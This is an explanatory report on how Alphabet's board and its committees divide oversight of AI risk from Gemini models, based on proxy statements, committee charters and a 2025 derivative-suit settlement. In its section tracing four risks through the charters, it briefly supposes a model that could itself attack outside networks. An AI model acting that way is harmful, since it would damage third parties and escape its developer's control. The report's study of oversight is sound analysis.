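# How Alphabet's Board of Directors Oversees AI Risk

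## What a board does, and who sits on Alphabet's

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google, including Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini family of AI models. The most advanced Gemini models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Building them carries ordinary business risks, such as lawsuits, fines and products that give harmful answers, as well as less ordinary ones, such as a model helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. Alphabet's board of directors, ten people whom shareholders elect every year, has final responsibility for overseeing all of these risks. Some shareholders want the board to assign oversight of AI in writing, but the board considers its current arrangements sufficient.

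### Directors and executives

Executives run a company by hiring, setting budgets, and deciding what to build and when to sell it. Directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest commitments, such as major acquisitions, and oversee how the executives handle strategy and risk. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, which the board last revised in January 2026, the directors select the chair and the chief executive, evaluate strategy, monitor results against the operating plan, and oversee risks ranging from product innovation to litigation. They may speak to any manager or employee they need, and may hire their own lawyers and experts at Alphabet's expense without asking management first. The board states that the guidelines are a flexible framework, not binding legal obligations.

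Directors work part-time. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board met eight times in 2025, and every director attended at least 75% of the meetings of the board and their own committees. For the year to June 2025, an ordinary outside director received $75,000 in cash and a $350,000 stock grant. Directors may sit on up to four public company boards, including Alphabet's, and some hold demanding jobs elsewhere. Robin Washington, for example, is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. Such directors mostly know what managers tell them. Alphabet relies on what it calls management reporting processes, including a yearly company-wide risk assessment, to show directors which risks are critical and what executives are doing about them.

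Oversight can mean anything from hearing a presentation to holding a veto, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Alphabet's written policy on deals with insiders is strict. It requires a committee of directors to review any such deal and find that it serves the company and its shareholders. For example, Alphabet licenses hangar space at Moffett Airfield in California to a company affiliated with Sergey Brin, a Google founder and Alphabet director, and charged it about $8.4 million from the start of 2025 through March 2026. Although the sum is tiny for Alphabet, the committee compared the price with market rates and had an independent real estate firm check the comparison. Outsiders can tell which decision goes to directors, which directors review it, and what test they apply. Most board oversight is less strict and leaves much less evidence for outsiders to examine.

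### The vocabulary of corporate governance

Here, the full Board means all ten directors acting together. Alphabet has five standing committees, which are permanent groups of directors to which the full Board delegates part of its work. Each has a written charter that sets out what the committee must oversee and what powers it has. The full Board adopts the charters, chooses each committee's members and can remove them at any time. It can also set up a temporary committee for a particular matter.

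A director is independent if the board finds that they have no disqualifying ties to the company, such as employment or payments. The board applies the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange where Alphabet's shares trade, and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The finding does not cover a director's knowledge of AI, and directors can still qualify after long service or with some business connections to the company. For example, L. John Doerr chairs the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, whose funds have invested alongside Alphabet's investment arms in several private companies and put about $120 million into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business. The board considered these dealings, judged that Doerr had no material interest in them, and classes him as independent.

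Shareholders learn most of this from the proxy statement, which a US public company sends them before the annual meeting to describe its board and the matters up for a vote. Alphabet issued its latest on 24 April 2026, for a meeting on 5 June. Item 407(h) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, in force since 2010, requires a company to disclose in the statement the extent of its board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that oversight, and how this affects the board's leadership structure. The item does not single out AI, and a company can comply without publishing board minutes, agendas or papers.

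Alphabet meets the requirement with about a page, mostly a chart that divides kinds of risk between the full Board and four of the committees. Under the governance guidelines, directors are expected to keep their deliberations confidential. An outsider can therefore find out how the board has arranged its oversight, but seldom what directors asked, or what managers told them, about a particular model. If the public documents don't mention a discussion, that is weak evidence that it never took place and no evidence that it did. Since only insiders have the records, the burden of showing that oversight works falls on them.

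Dissatisfied shareholders can vote against a director. Alphabet's directors need a majority of the votes at the meeting, and the board expects anyone who falls short to offer to resign, though it may refuse the resignation. Shareholders can also submit a shareholder proposal, a request that is put to a vote at the annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory, so even a majority vote would put pressure on the directors but not bind them. The board prints its reply, called the opposing statement, next to any proposal it wants shareholders to reject. The 2026 ballot had ten shareholder proposals, including one about the board's oversight of AI, and the board recommended voting against all ten.

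Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, and any damages go to the company. Such a suit can claim that directors breached their duty of oversight. Under Delaware law, that duty requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that reports risks to them, and to heed its warnings.

### From the board to Google DeepMind

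Alphabet (2026) describes itself in its press releases as a collection of companies, the largest of which is Google. Alphabet owns all of Google LLC, so an investor who wants a say in what Google does has to buy Alphabet's stock. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. Alphabet's board is therefore the only one in this ownership chain that answers to public shareholders, and a shareholder worried about Gemini has nobody else to petition.

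On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change in Google DeepMind's management in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it as chief executive, became chief scientist of Alphabet and chairman of DeepMind, which is a unit inside Google. He was not among the ten nominees for Alphabet's own board.

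The line of command therefore runs from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai to the board, and of the two men only Pichai is a director. The board appoints Alphabet's executive officers and can dismiss them. In April 2026 there were five: Pichai, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi, president and chief investment officer Ruth Porat, chief business officer Philipp Schindler, and chief legal officer Kent Walker. None of them came from Google DeepMind, though Walker's responsibilities include teams that work on responsible AI development, along with legal affairs, risk and compliance. So the directors can question at least two of their own appointees about AI risk: Pichai, who is responsible for the whole business, and Walker, who is responsible for its legal and policy side. The person who runs Gemini development is one level below them.

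Directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. That duty allows caution, since a reckless release could cost Alphabet a great deal. But it also makes safety partly a question of long-term value, which at least one senior scientist has found confining. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation (a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit). In an interview that Nolan cites, he said that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that may not be in the company's purest financial interest.

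### The ten directors

The table lists the directors shareholders elected in June 2026 and the committee seats Alphabet reported for them in April. For directors who joined before 2015, the year given is when they joined Google's board, because Alphabet did not yet exist.

| Director | Joined | Independent | Standing committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page, co-founder | 1998 | No | Executive (chair) |
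| Sergey Brin, co-founder | 1998 | No | Executive |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive | 2017 | No | Executive |
| John L. Hennessy, chair of the Board | 2004 | Yes | Nominating and Corporate Governance (chair) |
| Frances H. Arnold | 2019 | Yes | Nominating and Corporate Governance |
| R. Martin Chávez | 2022 | Yes | Audit; Risk and Compliance |
| L. John Doerr | 1999 | Yes | Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation |
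| Roger W. Ferguson Jr. | 2016 | Yes | Audit (chair); Risk and Compliance (chair) |
| K. Ram Shriram | 1998 | Yes | Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation |
| Robin L. Washington | 2019 | Yes | Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation (chair); Audit; Risk and Compliance |

Seven of the ten directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on the four committees that do the regular work. The fifth, the Executive Committee, consists of the two founders and Pichai, and did not meet in 2025. Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, has chaired the board since January 2018. The guidelines bar a current or recent employee from chairing the board unless two-thirds of the disinterested directors agree.

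Alphabet's board created the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risk. Its three members, Ferguson, Chávez and Washington, also make up the Audit Committee, which handles accounts, auditors and infrastructure risk. The new committee therefore added a charter and a set of meetings, but no additional directors. The Alphabet guidelines still leave it out of their list of standing committees, although the board revised the guidelines three months after creating the committee. This looks like a clerical error, since Alphabet's web page for the *Risk and Compliance Committee* names the same three members as the proxy statement.

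Alphabet's ten directors have served for about 17 years on average. Four joined before 2000, and the newest joined in 2022. Alphabet has no term limits because it believes directors become more useful as they learn the company. That may well be true of advertising or search, but it is harder to say whether it holds for frontier AI, where much of what a director needs to know is only a few years old.

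No news outlet appears to have reported a director joining or leaving since the June election. MarketBeat's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock*, an automated-looking item on an investor site, still described Arnold as a director when she sold shares on 1 December 2026. This is weak evidence and covers only one of the ten directors, but news outlets would probably have reported a change to the board of a company this size.

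Page and Brin together held 52.7% of the votes on 6 April 2026, so no proposal that both of them oppose can pass. They hold this majority with only about 11% of the voting shares because their Class B stock carries ten votes a share, against one for Class A and none for Class C. The figure predates 3 June, when Alphabet (2026) priced an $84.75 billion offering of new equity to pay for AI infrastructure. The sale is unlikely to have ended their control. Even if all the money had bought Class A shares at $262.73, the lowest price of the past year by MarketBeat's figures, the founders would still have about 51.6% of the votes, provided that they kept their own stock. Other shareholders can show how many of them are unhappy, but to change how the board works they have to persuade the directors or the founders.

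All sides agree that the full Board is ultimately responsible for AI risk, and the Board affirms this in the proxy statement. They disagree about which of the ten directors has the specific job of monitoring that risk, whether those directors know enough to judge what executives tell them, and whether they see plans to train or release a frontier model before executives decide.

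## How the board divides AI oversight among its committees

Four committees do the board's regular work, and none of their charters mentions AI. The full board and the committees each oversee some of the broader areas that include AI risks, such as strategy, legal risk and infrastructure. Which directors are responsible for a particular AI risk depends on the area it falls under, and some risks fall under several.

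### Who oversees what

The table gives the division of risks in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement and the number of meetings each group held in 2025.

| Group | Risks it oversees | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Board | Business strategy, product innovation, sales plans, policy matters, significant litigation and regulation, acquisitions, data privacy and cybersecurity | 8 |
| Audit Committee | Finance, tax and accounting; operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity and capacity | 13 |
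| Risk and Compliance Committee | Principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with laws and regulations | 1 (created in October) |
| Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee | Leadership assessment, management succession, pay and incentives | 5 |
| Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | Director and management succession, corporate governance, board effectiveness | 4 |
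| Executive Committee | None listed | 0 |

The full Board has the most important role in overseeing AI, since a new Gemini model is a product innovation and the cost of training it is part of business strategy. In its reply to a 2026 shareholder proposal, the board wrote that the full Board regularly discusses AI strategy and already oversees the risks of developing and deploying AI. It gave the committees supporting roles. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps oversee AI risks within its field, but only "as needed". The Audit Committee covers infrastructure, which presumably includes the data centres that AI depends on. The compensation committee oversees leadership matters, including "those relating to AI talent".

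These mentions of AI come from the board's reply, not from the charters. Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter*, which the board revised in January 2026, covers pay, succession and staff development without singling out AI talent. The *Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee Charter*, last revised in January 2025, does not mention AI either. The governance committee still has some indirect influence because it recommends directors for every other committee.

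The board has not explained who decides when AI work is "needed" from the Risk and Compliance Committee. The directors evidently think the committee's charter allows such work, since they assign it AI work in their reply. Read literally, though, the charter could exclude AI entirely, because it excludes any risk "for which other Board committees or the Board provide direct oversight" and the board maintains that the full Board oversees AI risk. The directors probably mean that the full Board handles AI strategy while the committee handles legal and reputational problems as they come up. The board could end that arrangement without amending a charter.

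### What changed in October 2025

Until October 2025 the Audit Committee was the Audit and Compliance Committee, and it oversaw most kinds of risk as well as the accounts. Its charter contained a list of the company's "major risk exposures", which an earlier shareholder proposal, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee*, quoted. On 22 October the board revised that charter and adopted a new one for the Risk and Compliance Committee. This is what happened to each item on the old list:

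| Item on the old list | Where it went |
|---|---|
| "financial" | Audit Committee, in more detail |
| "operational" | Divided between the Audit Committee ("operations and infrastructure") and the Risk and Compliance Committee ("operational risks") |
| "data privacy and security" | Neither charter; the proxy statement places "data privacy, including cybersecurity" with the full Board |
| "competition" | Neither charter names it, but the Risk and Compliance Committee oversees compliance with laws |
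| "legal, regulatory, compliance" | Risk and Compliance Committee |
| "civil and human rights" | Neither charter; the board states that the full Board is responsible for AI's human rights risks |
| "sustainability" | Neither charter |
| "reputational" | Risk and Compliance Committee |

Data privacy was the older of the two items that bear most directly on AI's effects on users. ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, a shareholder proposal from a coalition of faith-based and other investors, described the Audit Committee as already overseeing data privacy as part of operational infrastructure. The proposal probably dates from late 2019 or 2020, since it cites the 2019 proxy statement. The board added the other item, civil and human rights, to the charter in 2020, according to the 2026 proposal on AI oversight.

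Both items were still in the charter when shareholders filed the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), which criticized the charter for not expressly covering AI. The October 2025 revision therefore seems to have removed two subjects closely related to AI, but not an explicit reference to AI.

AI was on the Audit and Compliance Committee's agenda even though the committee's charter didn't mention it. The chair's letter in Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) credited regular reports from the committee and senior management with keeping the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI strategy. This is the board's own account, but it is some evidence that a committee can work on AI under a charter that doesn't name it, which makes it harder to tell from the new charters which committee, if either, took over those reports.

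Data privacy appears to have moved from a small committee to the full Board of ten directors. The full Board's list of risks in Alphabet's January 2023 governance guidelines ended with acquisitions and divestitures. The list in the 2026 proxy statement also includes data privacy and cybersecurity. The change gives data privacy more standing but perhaps less time, since the full Board has to cover it along with everything else in about eight meetings a year.

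Neither the Audit Committee's charter nor the new Risk and Compliance Committee's charter mentions human rights. The sponsors of the 2026 proposal believe this left a gap in accountability. They say the board removed human rights from both charters, but the board deleted the words from the Audit Committee's charter and left them out of the new one. The closest phrase in the new charter covers risks from the company's positions on "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations". The committee could discuss human rights under that phrase, but it refers to the company's positions on issues rather than the harm its products do to users.

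Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* still gives the committee the general purpose of discussing the company's "major risk exposures" with management, though without the old list. Its specific duties on risk now cover only finance and infrastructure. So the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee could each take up the same serious AI risk under their general purposes. The board prefers broad wording because it lets committees adapt as risks change, but such wording means no one outside the boardroom can tell which committee has taken on a risk.

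On 13 July 2026, five weeks after the annual meeting, the Audit Committee's charter still showed October 2025 as its last revision, so the board had not amended it since the meeting. The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter still showed its original date on 3 June, two days before the meeting, but the board may have changed it since.

### Why the board created the Risk and Compliance Committee

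The new committee came out of an antitrust dispute. In December 2021, a Detroit police and fire pension fund and the Bucks County employees' pension fund each brought a derivative suit against Alphabet's directors and officers. As Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet to Pour $500 Million Into Sweeping Internal Reforms* relates, they alleged that monopolistic practices in search, advertising and the Google Play store had exposed the company to billions of dollars in fines. The defendants denied wrongdoing but settled. Under Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), which the parties filed in May 2025, the board had to:

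- remove "certain regulatory and compliance matters" from the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter and rename it the Audit Committee;
- create a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee those matters; and
- see that the new committee gets periodic updates on the main risks and on improvements to compliance.

The settlement left the directors to write the new committee's charter, so they could have copied human rights, sustainability and data privacy into it. The settlement did not require the board to drop those items from its charters.

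Judge Rita Lin gave the settlement final approval on 30 September 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that she entered judgment on 22 October. The board adopted both charters the same day.

John Hennessy, the board's chair, gave shareholders a different explanation. In his letter in the 2026 proxy statement, he presented the committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and tied it to the board's evaluation of new technology "as broader generative AI comes into view", without mentioning the lawsuit. But Alphabet's own lawyer, Boris Feldman, had told Lin at a hearing in July that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript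 of Proceedings* (2025). Feldman did not believe the company would have agreed to the committee otherwise, and he recalled that the two sides had fought harder over it than over the money.

Feldman had a reason to give the lawsuit credit, because he wanted the judge to find that the settlement had achieved something. Still, the settlement's written terms and the date on the charters support him. Hennessy's letter is better evidence of what the board hopes to do with the committee than of why it exists. Once the directors had to create the committee, they may well have decided it would be useful for AI. But the settlement terms never mention AI, and competition is the only area of compliance risk they single out.

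The shareholders had alleged that directors heard repeated warnings but ignored them because insiders controlled the board. In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Judge Lin (2025) asked how a committee designed to bring warnings to directors would solve that problem. Her doubt applies to AI as much as to antitrust. At the hearing, she saw "real value" in the committee but noted that it did not address insider control directly and that it was hard to imagine a reform that would. It helps that all three members are independent, but they report to a board that includes the founders, who hold most of the votes that elect it.

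The settlement also covers the employees who supply the board's committee with information. Alphabet must keep compliance specialists who look for new or changing risks and work with engineers and product managers. It must also maintain two management groups, the Trust and Compliance Steering Committee and the Trust and Compliance Council. The Steering Committee, made up of vice presidents, meets at least six times a year and passes important matters to the Council. The Council includes several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive, and Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs it. It meets at least quarterly and helps the board's committee monitor Google's compliance.

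A warning about a Gemini model could reach directors by this route if someone treated it as a compliance matter. That might happen quickly if the model seemed to break a European rule, but it's less certain if the model had an alarming new ability that no law addressed. The settlement also allows other people to report directly to the board's committee, so a safety researcher might not have to go through the Council.

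Alphabet also agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance within ten years. Lin pointed out that this is a total, not an addition to existing spending. Feldman told her that Alphabet had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on the most comparable project, a program to centralize regulatory compliance. At the 2024 rate, Alphabet would spend $780 million on that project alone in ten years. Feldman expected the company to spend the $500 million well before the deadline. In an earlier case, it had committed $310 million over ten years and spent nearly all of it in five. As an example of why the board wanted flexibility, he suggested that most of the $500 million might go to AI regulation in Europe.

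Most of these terms last for at least four years after final approval, or until September 2029. The board can change the terms covering its committees and compliance staff sooner if it decides in good faith that they harm the company. To do so, it must consult outside lawyers, record its reasons, keep the change narrow and give the shareholders' lawyers 30 days' notice. The Risk and Compliance Committee is due to receive an update by the end of March 2027 on how the company has carried out the board and staffing terms.

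### What the committee can do

The Risk and Compliance Committee has broad rights to information under its charter. Managers must provide anything it reasonably requests about its responsibilities, and those in charge of risk or compliance may contact it at any time. The committee periodically reviews the main risks and what management has done, or plans to do, about them. But it receives formal reports only "as necessary or appropriate", and the charter does not list events that managers must report. A manager who failed to tell the committee that a model had done badly on a safety test would not break any specific rule in the charter.

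The committee can investigate matters that people bring to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's "books, records, facilities, and employees". Because Alphabet owns Google, this should include Google DeepMind. The three directors could read a model's test results and question the researchers who produced them without asking the chief executive's permission. The audit, compensation and governance committees already had this power, but in October 2025 the board gained a committee with more time to use it.

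Like the full Board, the committee can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense, and it alone approves their fees. This may be its most useful power for overseeing AI, because directors who can't judge a technical claim from Google DeepMind could pay an outside expert to check it.

The committee must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. Alphabet doesn't publish the minutes, but shareholders can sometimes obtain board records. The two pension funds got some through inspection demands before they sued in 2021. If the committee discussed a dangerous model, there should be a record that a court could examine.

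Its other duties include reviewing what Alphabet tells investors about risk, checking whether the company has enough risk and compliance staff, and reviewing its own charter every year. It approves changes to the Code of Conduct, but on almost everything else it monitors, discusses and recommends. For example, it can recommend appointing a risk or compliance executive, but the full Board decides.

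The charter does not give the committee the power to approve, delay or stop a product, or the right to hear about a model before its release. The Audit Committee, by contrast, chooses the company's independent auditors and approves deals with insiders. It can also review and approve, at least once a year, Alphabet's decisions to enter into swaps, which are contracts companies use to limit financial risks such as changes in interest rates. None of the four charters requires directors to approve the training or release of an AI model.

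In practice, three directors who objected to a release would be hard to ignore. If they learned of the release in time, they could take their objection to the full Board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The committee could also carry out the review of AI controls that Google promised in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It already has the access and budget for such a review, though its charter does not require one.

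### The same three directors on both committees

The Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee can coordinate easily because Ferguson chairs both and Chávez and Washington are the other members of each. If attackers stole user data from a Google data centre, for example, the Audit Committee would be concerned with the reliability of the infrastructure and any effect on the accounts, and the Risk and Compliance Committee with the legal consequences. The same three directors would hear about all of it, so neither committee would have to brief the other. The overlap also makes the vague boundary between the two charters less of a problem, because the same directors would oversee an AI risk whichever committee claimed it.

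The disadvantage is that the split brought in nobody new. Mary Kohler, a life sciences lawyer who worked with a separate risk committee at a biotechnology company, favors having one mainly because audit committees already have too much to do and members with financial expertise may miss risks outside their field. In her experience, a separate committee let compliance staff talk to directors without competing with finance for time. Alphabet can get that benefit, because risk now has its own meetings. But Ferguson, Chávez and Washington will probably still miss any technical problem they would have missed on the Audit and Compliance Committee.

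Kohler also warns that too many committees can overload directors, which is a reasonable worry at Alphabet. If the Board and its other committees meet as often as they did in 2025, and the Risk and Compliance Committee meets the minimum four times, each of the three would have about 25 meetings a year: 13 of the Audit Committee, four of the Risk and Compliance Committee and eight of the full Board. Washington also chairs the compensation committee, which would bring her to about 30, on top of her executive job at Salesforce. Ferguson is chief investment officer of a venture capital firm and sits on two other public company boards. On the same assumptions, Hennessy and Frances Arnold would have about 12 meetings each, and John Doerr and Ram Shriram about 13.

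The board has asked the directors with the heaviest committee load to watch legal and operational risk, including AI "as needed". Meeting counts are only a rough measure of that load, and the Audit Committee may meet less often now that it no longer oversees compliance. The board could have spread the work more evenly by putting Hennessy, a computer scientist, on the new committee. Any director may attend any committee's meetings, so he can sit in when it discusses AI, but he isn't required to.

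The committee met once in 2025, which is reasonable because the board only created it on 22 October. A quarterly schedule would produce about one meeting in the remaining ten weeks. The 2027 proxy statement should include a full year's count.

### Four AI risks, traced through the charters

If a group of publishers sued Google for training Gemini on their books, the full Board and two of its committees would have a clear reason to ask about the suit. The Risk and Compliance Committee oversees principal legal risks, and its charter specifically includes risks connected with the company's positions in litigation. The full Board oversees "significant litigation", and the Audit Committee would deal with how the company accounts for a possible loss. The main uncertainty is who would take the lead, because the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter doesn't define a "principal" legal risk and the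 proxy statement doesn't define "significant" litigation. Under its charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee would not be responsible for the case if the full Board took direct charge of it.

Suppose Gemini gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice and the story reaches the newspapers. The Risk and Compliance Committee would oversee the damage to Google's reputation and any legal claims. The decision to offer the chatbot to teenagers looks more like product innovation, which belongs to the full Board. It's unclear how serious the harm must be before directors hear about it. A chatbot with many millions of users will give some bad answers every day, and managers can't report them all, but the charters set no threshold for reporting a single grave case or a pattern of smaller ones. Under the old charter, discrimination against some users would have fallen to the Audit and Compliance Committee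 as a matter of "civil and human rights". The Board now assigns human rights risks from AI to the full Board, but no committee charter assigns them to anyone.

**A shortage of data-centre capacity.** Suppose Google can't get enough electricity for new data centres and has to delay training its next model. The Audit Committee is clearly responsible, because its charter covers infrastructure, "particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity". A shortage is also an operational risk, but the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes risks that another committee oversees directly. The full Board would probably discuss the shortage too, because it affects strategy. Of the four risks, this is the easiest to assign to a committee, and the only one for which the charters use an exact term, "capacity".

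**A model with a dangerous cyber capability.** Suppose that tests before release show that a new Gemini model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. Customers, or the model itself, could then attack somebody else. The full Board oversees "data privacy, including cybersecurity", but because the phrase treats cybersecurity as part of data privacy, most readers would take it to mean protecting Alphabet's systems and users' data from attack. The Audit Committee would have a reason to act if the model threatened Google's own infrastructure, and the Risk and Compliance Committee would have one if the model's release could lead to lawsuits or break the law. Neither committee's charter mentions harm to outsiders except through its effect on the company.

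The full Board would probably be responsible, because releasing the model would be a question of product innovation and strategy. It could refer the matter to the Risk and Compliance Committee, whose charter lets it take on additional topics. But no charter requires anyone to tell the directors about the test result, and the proxy statement doesn't describe any point before release when they would have to consider it. If executives judged their safeguards good enough, they could release the model without breaking any rule in the charters, and the directors might not hear of the danger until afterwards.

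## The board's case, and what its proxy statements disclose

The board maintains that its existing arrangements cover AI risk effectively. It has given its reasons twice, each time urging shareholders to reject a proposal to add AI to a committee's charter. The first opposing statement appeared in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), and the second in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement. Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025) listed three proposals with AI in their titles, but none of the titles mentioned a charter. Opposing statements are advocacy, but SEC rules forbid materially false or misleading statements in proxy materials. The board therefore has good reason to keep its claims true, but less reason to make them precise.

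### The argument for full-Board oversight

Put together, the two replies make an argument in five steps:

1. AI is part of almost everything Alphabet does and can cause almost any kind of trouble. In 2026 the board listed privacy, competition, legal compliance, child welfare, human rights, staffing and reputation among the areas that AI may affect.
2. A risk that spreads across the whole business belongs with the people who oversee the whole business, which means all ten directors.
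3. The committees help with the parts that fall within their own fields. Because their charters describe broad kinds of risk, they can take up a new AI problem without waiting for an amendment.
4. The committees report to the full Board, so all ten directors learn what the smaller groups have found.
5. Managers look for risks and reduce them before a product comes out, so the directors oversee a working system and don't have to do the checking themselves.

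The board concludes that naming AI in a charter would add nothing, especially since it considers its directors' expertise in technology "unmatched".

There are good reasons for this. Few people would expect Google to have a board committee for search, because search is its main business, and the same is becoming true of AI. Directors who approve spending on data centres should understand what could go wrong with the models trained there. Assigning AI to one committee could also lead the other directors to treat it as someone else's job. The 2026 proposal would have given the work to the Audit Committee, which already meets more often than any other committee. Under the present arrangement, the seven directors who don't sit on that committee, including Hennessy, a computer scientist, also oversee AI.

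But the first two steps prove less than they seem to. Legal and reputational risks also run through the entire company, and the board still gave them to a committee in October 2025. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Hennessy recommended that committee for the "specialized focus" it brings to regulatory and operational risks. So the board accepts that a committee with a written duty can help oversee a wide-ranging risk while the full board remains responsible. The 2026 proposal asked for the same arrangement, with a committee that would oversee AI and discuss significant matters with the full board. To answer it, the board needs a reason to treat AI differently from legal risk. The closest it comes is to say that AI touches many areas at once, which is also true of legal risk.

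### Whether accountability becomes clearer

In its 2026 reply, the board wrote that discussion by all the directors ensures "clear accountability". That is true in one sense, because no director can say that AI was another committee's responsibility, and all ten stand for election every year. Hennessy has a particular responsibility as chair, since Alphabet describes him as the person best placed to draw up agendas that keep directors focused on the most critical matters. If AI risk never came up, shareholders would know to ask him why.

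Responsibility shared by ten directors is harder to enforce, though. If three directors had a written duty to review AI risk, a shareholder who thought they had neglected it could vote against those three, or just against their chair. When all ten share the duty, the shareholder has to vote against everyone or pick a target more or less at random. The founders hold a majority of the votes, so neither approach would remove a director they wanted to keep, but shareholders could at least make a specific complaint by voting against a committee chair. Three directors who had to report on AI risk would also have to read the papers first, while ten directors with a long agenda may each assume that another has read them closely.

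The full board also includes Pichai, whose work it oversees, and the two founders. The board partly addresses this objection by holding a private session of the independent directors alongside every regularly scheduled board meeting. Seven directors could therefore talk candidly about AI risk several times a year. But board policy keeps managers out of these sessions, so the directors couldn't question them there about a model. A committee, by contrast, can call in a senior manager and question them without the chief executive in the room.

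Giving the full Board responsibility for AI risk makes it clear who would be answerable after a disaster, but leaves it less clear who should look for the warning signs beforehand.

### Broad charters, and the words that left them

The case for flexible charters is reasonable because AI changes quickly. A 2023 charter that singled out chatbots might have looked dated once companies began to release agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for users. But the board's version of the argument has weakened since the board first made it.

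In 2024 the board argued that the charter of the Audit and Compliance Committee "already subsumed" AI within its broader categories, which it said included data privacy and human rights. The October 2025 revision removed both from the committee charters. Yet in 2026 the board again relied on the "existing broad categories" in those charters, and again listed privacy and human rights among the areas that AI may affect. The board's argument depends on the charters covering the areas where AI can do harm, and they now name fewer of them.

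The full Board's list of risks did not grow to make up the difference; its wording is identical in Alphabet's 2024 and 2026 proxy statements. Data privacy and cybersecurity were already on the list in 2024, when the Audit and Compliance Committee also oversaw them. In October 2025 the committee stopped overseeing data privacy and the full Board continued to, although the charters alone might suggest that the Board took the subject over then. Human rights is not on the full Board's list in either year, even though the board now assigns AI's human rights risks to the full Board.

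The board also argued in 2024 that a charter's wording doesn't show how much time a committee spends on a subject. This is correct, and the committee's own work on AI at the time is an example. But the board relied on charter wording elsewhere in the same proxy statement, where it reassured shareholders about human rights by pointing out that the committee's charter "specifically codified" that responsibility. If a written duty is evidence of oversight for human rights, the lack of one for AI should be some evidence of weaker oversight, though perhaps not much.

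### The effect of "as needed"

In its 2024 reply, the board wrote that the Audit and Compliance Committee regularly received reports from senior managers on new AI technology, its use in products and related business plans. In 2026 the board wrote that the Risk and Compliance Committee assists with the company's principal risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". In the same reply, it described the Audit Committee's work without mentioning AI. Taken at face value, this means a committee that regularly heard about AI has been replaced by one that hears about it as needed. The regular reports may have continued, though the board no longer says they do.

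"As needed" may just be standard legal wording. Alphabet also uses the phrase for routine matters, such as the committee's approval of changes to the Code of Conduct. The board might mean only that the committee takes up an AI problem when one falls within its field. But in its answer to a 2026 proposal on content moderation, the board credited the same committee with "rigorous oversight" of the legal, policy and reputational risks involved, with no qualifier. A shareholder who read both replies would conclude that the committee has a firmer duty to oversee content moderation than to oversee AI.

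The qualifier makes the sentence impossible to contradict, because any amount of discussion about AI, including none, could be described as what was needed. Shareholders can't use it to show that the committee fell short, and the committee's members can't use it to tell when to step in. The board could fix this by naming a trigger, such as a model failing a safety test.

"Regularly" is also an imprecise word. In April 2026, answering a proposal on data privacy, the board wrote that the Risk and Compliance Committee "meets regularly" in private session with important managers, including the chief legal officer and chief compliance officer "as appropriate". The claim may well be accurate, but the committee was then only six months old and had had little time to establish a regular pattern of meetings.

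The fourth step of the argument, that committees report to the full board, has a similar qualifier. The board leaves it out of its 2026 reply, but in its general account of risk oversight, committees report on their areas "when appropriate". Some discretion is sensible, because ten directors can't hear everything. But all the directors may learn of an AI risk only if somebody decides that the committee needs to look at it and the committee then decides that the full board should hear about it.

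### Managers' reviews before release

The board describes a lot of work by managers. A Google team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find harmful outputs ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google also works with outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. Alphabet describes the safety evaluations of Gemini 3 as the most comprehensive for any Google model at that point. The company also keeps records of where the data for each AI model came from and how it used them.

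Directors are supposed to judge whether the managers' checks are good enough and whether managers act on the results, particularly when a bad result would delay a launch. Excellent checks would give directors less to worry about, which counts in the board's favor, but the existence of checks can't show that directors are doing their part. In 2026 the board wrote that the company regularly considers "the risks and benefits of new technologies before release", and in that passage it attributed the work to managers and specialist teams.

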